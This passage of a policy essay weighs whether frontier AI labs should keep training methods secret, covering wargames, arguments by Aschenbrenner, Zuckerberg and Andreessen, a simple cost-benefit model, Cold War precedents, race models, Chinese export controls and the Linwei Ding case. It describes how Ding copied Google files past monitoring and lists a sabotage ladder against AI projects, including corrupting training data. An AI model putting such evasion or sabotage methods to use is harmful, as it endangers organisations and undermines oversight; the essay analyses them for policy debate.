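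The games show what the players expected states to do. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, many of whom worked on AI risk or were training to do so, and those who played China were guessing how its government would behave. They also risked nothing if they were caught. Amodei pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that real attacks have diplomatic consequences and use up scarce resources. The results are more useful as a warning to defenders, since even players who knew the subject well often forgot to protect their research.

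### Stopping theft or stopping publication

Anyone who fears that China will obtain a method has the same reason to oppose its publication as its theft, yet most advocates of secrecy concentrate on theft. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances, so he had little need to ask for less publishing. He clearly approved, comparing AI researchers with the physicists who kept fission results from Nazi Germany. Amodei is more selective. Anthropic hides its compute multipliers, but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, so that others could benefit.

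*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. They wrote that governments and developers "may need to restrict what information can be published", especially the riskiest algorithmic secrets. They suggested studying several legal precedents:

- the Invention Secrecy Act, under which the American government can keep a patent application secret
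- the "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain nuclear information as classified from the moment someone produces it
- prior restraint, or censorship before publication
- export controls on weapons technology.

Barnett and Scher suggested these as research topics and did not draft a law. But such a rule could bind university researchers and open-source developers, who never agreed to keep a company's secrets. Aschenbrenner's proposals, by contrast, mostly concern people who work at the labs.

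Their reasons also differ from his. They want an international halt to frontier AI development, which governments could enforce by monitoring large collections of chips. Better algorithms let a developer do more with fewer chips, so the halt becomes harder to enforce as they spread. On this view, publishing a method is dangerous even if China already has it, because smaller and less visible groups can then use it too.

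### Does the argument assume a race?

Critics can object that this reasoning assumes a race between America and China, and that treating AI research as a weapons programme could help to start one. Aschenbrenner argues that the value of superintelligence would create a race anyway. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he supported talks with China and thought the two countries might agree on narrow measures against AI systems acting on their own. But he found it "hard to imagine them slowing down significantly" with so much economic and military value at stake.

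Aschenbrenner also argued that secrecy would make a race safer. A lead of one or two years would let the American side spend, say, six extra months checking that a superintelligent system was under control, but if the lead were only one or two months, neither side would dare to pause. He thought American labs couldn't rely on speed alone to stay ahead, because China might build larger data centres and take fewer precautions.

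This reply depends on what the leader would do with the extra time. In Intelligence Rising, no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. The players were not governments, but they were unusually worried about AI risk, and they still didn't use a lead the way Aschenbrenner hoped. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, so a longer lead might create new dangers.

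The reply also depends on AGI being close. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's claims that it is imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has advanced quickly since then, which makes short timelines harder to dismiss. But if AGI took another 20 years, most of the methods labs guard today would be obsolete before it arrived, and labs would have much less reason to hide them now.

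Barnett and Scher show that someone can favour secrecy without wanting to race. They think it would be too dangerous for the American government to try to build superintelligence first, partly because this could push China into an arms race or provoke it to sabotage American labs. They still want labs to guard their methods, since that would also help with a halt to AI development. But they ask whether security could be too strong, because countries that can't see into each other's AI projects may find it harder to trust that a rival has stopped.

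## The case that secrecy without strong security stops everyone except spies

Aschenbrenner thought labs' security was weak and concluded that they should guard their methods much more closely. Others agreed that security was weak but concluded that closed research does more harm than good. If Chinese intelligence can read a lab's unpublished work anyway, withholding it only keeps it from people who don't steal, such as university researchers, small companies and developers in allied countries. Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made versions of this argument in 2024.

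### Zuckerberg's letter

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter defending open source AI, by which he meant open-weight models like Meta's Llama. In a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, he responded to people who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. He thought closing them "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He argued that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from having the security to prevent it.

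These are general claims, and he didn't cite a known theft to support them. But some people who kept their models closed agreed with him about the risk, as Amodei had when discussing Claude 2's weights.

Zuckerberg was writing about weights. Algorithmic insights are easier to steal than weights but harder to use. Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal everything about how the company trained it, so a lab could follow Zuckerberg's advice and still keep its best methods secret.

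### Andreessen's argument with Khosla

Andreessen made his version of this argument in March 2024, while arguing on X with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, partly for no longer making its work open source, and Khosla called the lawsuit a distraction. According to *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024), Khosla had also defended the company's decision to publish less. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). He thought AI was even more serious for national security.

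Andreessen then took the comparison literally, writing that if AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI ought to have strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards day and night. Instead, he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He wrote that a spy could simply bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and he assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He concluded that the government had to nationalise OpenAI immediately.

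He then posted: "Of course every part of this is absurd." He wrote that AI was mathematics, not a nuclear weapon, and that companies and open-source developers should be free to work on it. He had accepted Khosla's analogy only to show that it had absurd consequences. His remark about nightly downloads was part of that argument, so it is not evidence that China had broken into anything.

Still, Andreessen seems to have believed that such companies were easy to rob. In January 2024 he had told the economist Tyler Cowen, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, that "Software companies are very easily penetrated", and had given the same example of a cleaner with a USB stick. He was making a separate argument there, that hiding code doesn't remove its flaws and that anyone who steals the code can find them all. He thought it safer to publish the code, let many people look for problems, and design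 the software to stay secure even when attackers can read it.

That reasoning doesn't apply to algorithmic insights. Knowing about a flaw doesn't help an attacker once someone has fixed it, but a better training method remains useful to a rival no matter how many people have inspected it.

Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Khosla also accepted the point about security, and Confino quoted him as saying that "national cyber help and protection should be given and required" for the most advanced AI. So Khosla and Andreessen agreed that the labs needed better protection if their work was as dangerous as Khosla said. Khosla wanted the government to help provide it, while Andreessen rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons and wanted research to stay open.

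Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, has reportedly gone further. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a talk summary on the website of their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, called keeping secrets "always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. This is a poor argument, because nationality is weak evidence that someone is a spy, and a spy can only pass on what they have access to.

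### Their business interests

Both men had a financial interest in open models. Meta had built its AI strategy around Llama, so restrictions on open weights would have hurt it more than OpenAI. Andreessen's firm had led a €385 million investment in the French developer Mistral, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). When the firm's Midha, Bornstein and Radovanovic explained the investment, they described Mistral's mission as bringing open source models to the world.

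Andreessen's interests were mixed, however, because his firm and Khosla's both owned shares in OpenAI (Garfinkle, 2024, *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future*). Khosla's interests were simpler, since his firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019 and he was defending the company's right to keep its research closed.

Meta later departed from the policy in Zuckerberg's letter. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without its weights and let only selected partners build on it. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In August it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, which Fortune (2026) thought might be Meta's attempt to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which Meta's AI chief called the most capable American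 open-weight model so far, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

If closing a model only disadvantages America and its allies, Meta should have opened Muse Spark in April. The delay suggests that commercial considerations mattered to Meta at least as much as the argument about spies. That argument could still be right, and we can check it with a little algebra.

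### When leaky secrecy still pays

Consider one insight and one rival state, and let:

- p be the chance that the state gets the insight during its useful life if the lab withholds it
- V be the harm if the state gets it
- C be what everyone else loses because the lab doesn't publish.

If the lab publishes, the state gets the insight for certain and the harm is V. If the lab withholds it, the expected harm from the state is only pV, but other people lose C. Withholding is therefore better when pV + C is less than V, which is the same as:

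(1 − p)V > C

The left side is the harm that secrecy prevents, and the right side is what secrecy costs.

Suppose V is 100 and C is 20. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. If the state has an even chance of getting the insight despite secrecy, p is 0.5 and secrecy prevents 50 units of harm. That outweighs its drawbacks of 20, so the lab should withhold the insight. If p is 0.9, secrecy prevents only 10 units of harm and has the same drawbacks, so the lab should publish. The harm prevented equals the drawbacks at p = 0.8, or in general at p = 1 − C/V.

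Zuckerberg's claim that closing models "will not work" implies that p is close to 1. If he is right, withholding is a mistake whenever it deprives other people of any benefit. Withholding can also be a mistake at a lower p. If C were 50, it would be a mistake at any p above 0.5. But if C were only 5, a lab would be right to withhold an insight even with a 90% chance of losing it. Weak security alone therefore doesn't determine whether a lab should publish.

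The probability p has to cover every way the state might get the insight, including careless talk, distillation and independent discovery. Suppose Chinese researchers have a 60% chance of finding the method themselves in time, and spies have an independent 50% chance of stealing it. The chance that neither happens is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so p is 0.8. Perfect protection against theft would only lower p to 0.6.

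Some of these routes, such as distillation, are also hard to close without restricting American companies. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta had used the technique to train Muse Glimmer on the outputs of Muse Spark.

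People will also disagree about C, which includes the experiments that academics can't build on and the products that small companies can't make. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg objected to keeping AI safe through "an extreme concentration of power". If secrecy helps a few companies stay ahead, anyone who shares that worry should count that concentration as part of C. Someone who thinks most unpublished methods are minor engineering tricks will choose a much smaller number.

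### Four replies

Defenders of secrecy can reply that even a poorly guarded secret is worth keeping. Their arguments are easiest to compare at p = 0.9, where withholding fails in the example.

The formula treats a stolen insight as if it were as useful to the state as a published one. But theft takes time, and the thief may get only part of the method. A spy who steals a training method halfway through its useful life, or gets the code without the settings that make it work, might do only half the harm. If a theft does a fraction f of the harm that publication would do, V becomes fV in the case of theft, and the condition for withholding is:

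(1 − pf)V > C

With p at 0.9 and f at 0.5, secrecy prevents 55 units of harm instead of 10, so withholding pays easily.

This is probably the best of the replies, because few thefts are both instant and complete. It is weaker against a spy who already has continuous access to a lab, since that spy might read a method months before the lab would have published it, and f could then even be greater than 1. It also does little for a method that someone can explain in a sentence, because a thief would get either the whole method or nothing useful.

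A state must also know what to look for. A lab's computers contain failed experiments, abandoned code and ideas that briefly seemed promising, while a published paper picks out one idea that worked, explains it and gives evidence. So p should be the chance that a state both obtains an insight and recognises its value, which is lower than the chance that it obtains the insight. If a state has a 90% chance of obtaining the insight and, having obtained it, an 80% chance of recognising its value, p is 0.72. Secrecy then prevents 28 units of harm, which is more than the 20 units lost through secrecy.

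How easily a spy can identify a lab's important ideas depends on what the spy can see. Someone who copies an entire codebase may struggle to find the important parts, but in slides prepared for management, the lab has already picked them out. A recruited employee can explain what matters. A lab's public successes also provide hints, as happened with o1.

Publication also helps states that cannot spy well. Zuckerberg and Andreessen were mainly worried about China, but every government can read a public paper. Counting these other states increases the harm that withholding can prevent, and the left side of the formula becomes the sum of (1 − p)V over every state. If China has a p of 0.9 and a V of 100, as before, and a group of less capable states has a p of 0.2 and a combined V of 15, secrecy prevents 10 units of harm from China and 12 from the others. The total of 22 is just enough to justify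 withholding.

That result depends on the weaker states being able to use what they read. A country without good spies often also lacks advanced chips and experienced AI engineers, so a new method for training huge models may not help it much. A cheap way to improve an existing open model would be more useful. This reply therefore matters more for some insights than others. It also applies to criminals and other private groups.

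Finally, a lab that withholds a method can still improve its security before anyone steals it, whereas it can't take back a published paper. Suppose the insight is useful for two years, and the state has the same chance of stealing it each year if it hasn't already done so. A total p of 0.9 implies a chance of about 68% a year. If the lab improves its security after the first year and cuts the second year's chance to 10%, the total falls to about 0.72, which is low enough to justify withholding.

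The lab can also publish later, which lowers C. If a year's delay harms other people by 10 units instead of 20, the break-even point rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

The option to improve security later is only valuable if the lab might use it. According to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, in May 2026 researchers reported a flaw that exposed reasoning text that leading American labs had tried to hide, and the companies had done nothing about it by August. Later improvements also can't protect a method that China has already taken.

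### Better security or publication

If a lab's secrets leak so often that withholding them isn't worthwhile, it can either publish them or guard them better. The formula shows what better security would have to achieve, but leaves out its price. Call that S, including money, inconvenience and slower research. If security reduces p to a new value q, guarding the insight is better than publishing it when:

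(1 − q)V > C + S

In the example, if a lab cuts p from 0.9 to 0.5, secrecy prevents 50 units of harm. Other people still lose 20, so the extra security is worthwhile if S is less than 30. Otherwise, the lab should publish. Smaller improvements can be useless. If the lab only cuts p to 0.85, secrecy prevents 15 units of harm and other people still lose 20, so publishing would be better even if the extra security were free.

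Strong security could be very expensive. Transformer quoted Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky as saying that stopping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures, which he thought a fast-moving AI company couldn't adopt in the near term. Khosla wanted to require protection without slowing advanced AI, which may be impossible. However, the same vetting and hardened computers protect many insights at once, so a lab with dozens of valuable methods can justify security that would be too expensive to protect just one.

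The right choice also varies within a lab. Research that is very useful to outsiders but does little for a hostile state has a high C and a low V, so the lab should publish it however good its security is. Amodei put Anthropic's interpretability work in roughly this category. The company's compute multipliers have a much higher V, which makes them a better candidate for protection. But they would also help honest developers, so C is high too, and the decision depends much more on p.

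A company may not make the choice that is best for everyone. Outsiders bear most of C, while the company gains when its competitors can't read its work. For the company, C may even be negative, so it would benefit from withholding an insight even if China were certain to get it. Much of V also falls on other people, so the company has less reason than the public to spend money on preventing theft. The company could easily end up with closed research and weak security, which neither Khosla nor Andreessen wanted.

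## The case for open research as the better defence

Some critics would reject concealment even if it worked perfectly (p = 0 in the formula above), because they think withholding an insight can do more harm than good (C > V). One group believes that a country stays ahead by letting its scientists build on each other's work quickly and in public. Another worries more about what frightened governments might do, and wants rivals to be able to see how far each other's AI projects have got. These ideas lead to different policies, since a lab can publish its methods without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough, and can let inspectors in without publishing anything.

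### The Corson report

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) is the founding text for the idea that openness makes a country safer. People usually call it the Corson report, after Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell who chaired the panel. At the time, American officials believed the Soviet Union was using American science to improve its weapons, and some wanted tighter controls on what researchers could publish or discuss with foreigners.

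Cryptography, the study of codes, had already caused a dispute. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong new ciphers, in a field the National Security Agency had largely had to itself. The agency feared this work would help foreign governments hide their messages. By 1982 a voluntary agreement let the agency read cryptography papers before publication and negotiate changes. Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent the new ciphers, briefed the panel, as did Admiral Bobby Inman of the CIA. In a speech that January, which Corson quoted in *What price security*, Inman said it was "quite difficult" to balance scientists' desire to publish against the government's need to protect some information.

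The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, much of it directly relevant to weapons, and had given spying assignments to some scientists on exchange visits. But it found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the problem. It doubted that the Soviet military could soon get much out of published science, and noted that Americans learned from Soviet research in return. It argued that controls would slow American science, make it harder for universities to train researchers, and fail to protect information for long, because the Soviet Union had so many other ways to get it. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

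It did not want everything published. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
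4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the National Academies panel recommended considering classification only for government-supported work that would clearly lead to military products soon. For the rest, the government could bar citizens of certain countries from a project and have 60 days to request changes to a paper, but the university would decide whether to publish. The panel thought the arrangement for cryptography was unlikely to suit other fields.

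A frontier lab's new training method would probably meet the first two criteria. AI research turns into products quickly, and a training method is a production technique with civilian and military uses. It is also the type of knowledge that worried the panel most, the know-how people gain from working on a project for a long time. Whether China would get a significant military benefit soon is harder to judge. The last criterion often isn't met, because Chinese labs publish good methods of their own, but a breakthrough that only one American lab has made could meet it. Someone could therefore accept the Corson criteria and still want to conceal a few of the most valuable insights.

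Security by accomplishment also works only if openness helps the leading country at least as much as its rival. The panel acknowledged that more scientific information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back, because American science was more advanced. A published method that speeds up both countries equally benefits everyone but doesn't widen the lead. The argument is stronger when the leader can make better use of what everyone knows. America's advantage in chips might make this possible in AI, since its labs can apply the same published method on a larger scale.

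### Reagan's directive

In September 1985 President Reagan made much of the panel's advice into policy by signing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government has to classify the work, and agencies should decide whether to classify it before they award the money. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985) presented the policy as an answer to fears that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrict open science.

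*Physics Today*'s editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone in a debate under way since 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* was less enthusiastic, and warned that the directive and its accompanying memorandum left the administration a loophole. The directive does allow any restrictions that Congress has already put into law. It has lasted, though, and Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guidance page for its researchers, still relies on the directive's definition.

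That definition makes NSDD-189 much less useful to people who want frontier labs to publish, because the directive protects scientists from secrecy that the government imposes but does nothing about secrecy that a company chooses. Fundamental research means work whose results scientists "ordinarily" publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research, which companies ordinarily restrict. The directive protects a university team that develops a training method with federal money and plans to publish it, but a company that develops the same method and keeps it secret is doing proprietary research.

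### Open models and security by obscurity

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a broader case for openness in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a later commentary, he believed secrecy might be tempting in the short term but would do more harm than good in the long term, so open societies would tend to develop better technology than secretive rivals. However, he defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. A government could meet that standard by telling voters what its AI systems can do and what risks they pose, while keeping the training recipe secret.

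Current advocates of open models, such as Meta and the companies behind the industry letter that Microsoft posted, apply similar reasoning to American leadership in AI. Others defend openness mainly for its benefits to society. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun as calling the benefits of open source AI for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity "overwhelming". Even if he is right, secrecy could still lengthen America's lead over China, so a government would have to weigh those benefits against that lead.

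Andreessen's argument that publishing code lets many people look for flaws is familiar in computer security, where experts use "security by obscurity" as an insult for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the criticism to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used."

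Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-made system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence because it leaves flaws unfound, encourages false confidence, and stops other designers from learning from mistakes. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it before telling the public. Openness helps only if people look for flaws in the code and developers fix them.

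Kerckhoffs's principle works because a cipher has a design that can be public and a key that its users keep secret. If an enemy steals the key, the users can replace it. An algorithmic insight has no such key, because the design itself is the valuable part.

Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful to a lab that wants to keep secrets. The lab can publish the design of its access controls, or at least show it to many outside experts, without publishing the research they protect. It should assume that a spy knows where it keeps its research and how its staff communicate. A lab that relies mainly on not publishing to protect itself from spies is making the mistake Kerckhoffs warned about.

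### Letting rivals see each other's progress

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that trying to win a secret race to superintelligence would be dangerous even for the leader. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that if one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Either outcome could threaten a rival's survival, so the rival would try to stop the project.

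They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They described an escalation ladder with these steps:

- Spies find out about a rival's AI project.
- Agents or hackers secretly damage it, for example by corrupting training data.
- The state openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies.
- It attacks the data centres physically.
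- It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every country expects its rivals to respond like this, none can gain by rushing to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues believed the major AI powers were already in this position, because their AI projects were so easy to spy on and sabotage. They wrote that spying on most companies would require only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

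Espionage helps to keep the peace in this scheme. A government that can't see into a rival's data centre might mistake an ordinary commercial AI service for a superintelligence project and attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted countries to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they would not have to depend on spies. They suggested, as a speculative idea, that AI systems could one day inspect a site's code and report only whether the site was following the rules, without revealing how anything worked.

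They still wanted labs to protect their research. They listed "research ideas" alongside model weights as the core information to secure, and recommended limiting access to weights, vetting staff and even closing the blinds during internal presentations. But they wanted enough security to stop terrorists and insiders who might leak models for ideological reasons, not enough to stop a superpower. They thought stopping a superpower could take years and would require removing many of the foreign researchers American labs depend on. At most of these companies, they wrote, more than a tenth of researchers were Chinese nationals. They also thought security that strict would alarm China and make sabotage more likely.

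This is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's policy, though both assume that superintelligence could decide which country dominates. But it isn't a case for publication. Hendrycks and colleagues criticised people who want to release the weights of advanced American models freely, and proposed an international ban on releasing models as capable as expert virologists.

A spy who can see a lab's progress can usually see its methods too. A Slack channel that shows how well a training run is going may also explain how the model is being trained. If America tolerates Chinese espionage to keep China calm, it also gives away the insights that might have kept America ahead. Inspections could in principle separate the two kinds of information, but they require both governments to cooperate, and they depend on technology that was still speculative when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. A clear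 view of a rival's progress could also provoke an attack if it shows that the rival has nearly finished.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

A simple mathematical model suggests another reason for caution about transparency. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

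c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much safety the teams would choose if no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The answer depends on what the teams know. The table gives the formulas, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and the resulting risk of disaster in two examples with two teams.

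| What each team knows | Safety level, up to a maximum of 1 | Risk if e = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ/(en) | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 42% | 42% |

When everyone's capability is public, a leader that sees a close competitor cuts safety to stay in front. If enmity between teams is 1 and the leader's advantage is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take the biggest risks but seldom win.

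Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but labs that constantly test their own systems can't realistically remain ignorant, so the choice is between the other two rows. In the first example, where the teams are bitter enemies, publicity makes the race more dangerous. In the second, publicity makes it safer. The teams there are less hostile, but they can gain more by cutting corners because capability varies less. So even this model does not always favour secrecy.

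It also assumes that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule for a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is:

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The parameter m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one state's score is 0.5 higher, it has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information makes the race safer than private information unless m is high. States that discover they are close take more risks, but those that discover they are far apart compete less, and the second effect is larger unless small leads are very likely to decide the race.

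It's unclear which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected m to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. If labs can reach superintelligence by scaling up familiar methods, small leads may matter a lot and publicity could be dangerous. If they need an unpredictable breakthrough, publicity is more likely to help.

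Neither model includes sabotage, inspections or treaties, which are central to Hendrycks and colleagues' plan. A team that sees a close rival can respond only by changing its own level of safety. So the models don't refute the plan, but they suggest that showing rivals each other's progress could backfire if nothing stops them from racing. Armstrong and colleagues also recognised that secrecy can prevent rivals from building trust, and suggested sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity.

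### Openness now and openness later

The models treat each team's capability as fixed, so they cover news about progress but not the publication of methods, which also makes rivals more capable. If a published method helps the runner-up catch up, the gap Δ shrinks and the leader has more reason to neglect safety. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers this effect and concludes that openness could be good in the short run and dangerous later.

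In the short run, he expected publishing algorithms and code to spread useful technology at little cost, and thought almost any increase in openness was desirable. In the longer run, companies might invest less in research if competitors could copy everything, but researchers would also waste less time repeating each other's work. He guessed that a lab that became more open would probably speed up progress overall.

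Bostrom worried most about the final stage before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, their abilities will depend mostly on computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader might then be overtaken if it took the safety pause that Aschenbrenner later hoped a long lead would allow, or if it used a safe system that ran more slowly than an unsafe one. Bostrom also saw advantages in a close race, because it makes a small group less likely to control the technology, but he thought it would probably increase the risk of catastrophe.

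Bostrom pointed out that early publication might do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time the race reached its final stage. A lab could therefore publish freely at first and become secretive later. But a lab that may stop publishing at any moment can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise is one of the best reasons to be open. Somebody would also have to recognise when the final stage had begun. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that it was already near, so he could accept much of Bostrom's reasoning about early openness and still want labs to become secretive immediately.

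Bostrom's view of openness depended on what a lab would share. He thought labs should share safety techniques unless doing so revealed too much else, and that they should generally be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. He was less sure whether they should disclose their capabilities. Doing so would help society prepare and make it easier for a government to take over a leading project, but could also intensify the race. Labs could tell outsiders what a system can do, how they test it and who controls it while keeping their best training method secret.

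### China's open labs and export controls

Chinese labs have published a lot of their research, which complicates the case for American secrecy. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described how it trained the model, and other Chinese companies also release powerful open-weight models. American researchers can study this work without spying. If labs in both countries publish, each country learns from the other, as the Corson panel said American and Soviet scientists did. If American labs stop publishing, they can still read Chinese papers for as long as Chinese labs keep publishing them.

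The Chinese government has begun to tighten control over AI exports. In July 2026 the consultancy Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how they release model weights. On 16 October the government published draft controls covering 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it online. They would exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

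The draft would ban some technology exports outright. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, listed the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or important government work. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that six days after the draft appeared, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. So Beijing was tightening its oversight while still letting leading companies release their models.

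The exemption for public technology resembles the Corson panel's advice not to control information that is freely available. But it covers only what companies have already released, so a company might still need permission to export an unpublished method.

China's openness doesn't prove that openness is the best policy for a country in the lead. A lab that is behind has fewer secrets to lose, and it can attract users and researchers by giving its work away. The Chinese analysts in the Global Times article attributed the new controls partly to the country's progress, since China now exports technology as well as importing it. If Chinese labs catch up and Beijing starts to restrict their best methods, American researchers will have less Chinese work to read. America would also more often be the only country publishing an important method, so the Corson criteria themselves would justify more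 secrecy.

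## The prosecution of Linwei Ding for taking Google's AI secrets

Advocates and critics of secrecy both assume that people can get secrets out of American AI companies. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took secrets from the company in 2022 and 2023, and his trial left an unusually detailed public record of how he did it. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage for China. In August the judge threw out every espionage conviction because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help China's government when he took the files. Many accounts of the case mention only the jury's verdict.

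### How Ding copied the files

Ding joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software for its data centres, especially software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI developers use, run efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential files from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He pasted material from internal documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

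Prosecutors' count of the files rose from more than 500 in 2024 to more than 1,000 in 2025. By the trial, they counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. They argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets.

Less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company developing software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer, with a salary of 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), a bonus and stock. Ding spent almost five months in China from late October 2022 and attended meetings to raise money for the company.

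By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. It planned to make cluster management software, which divides AI work among thousands of chips so that they act as one supercomputer. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and advises start-ups, invested in Zhisuan for a 7% stake. That November Ding spoke at MiraclePlus's investor conference in Beijing. According to The Wire China, he claimed on one of his slides that "Fewer than 10 people worldwide" could build computing platforms on such a scale and that he was one of them. Five days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's platform that included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He never told Google about either company.

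Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding was uploading more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies of Google's information, without mentioning the files he had taken earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. That month he also downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned.

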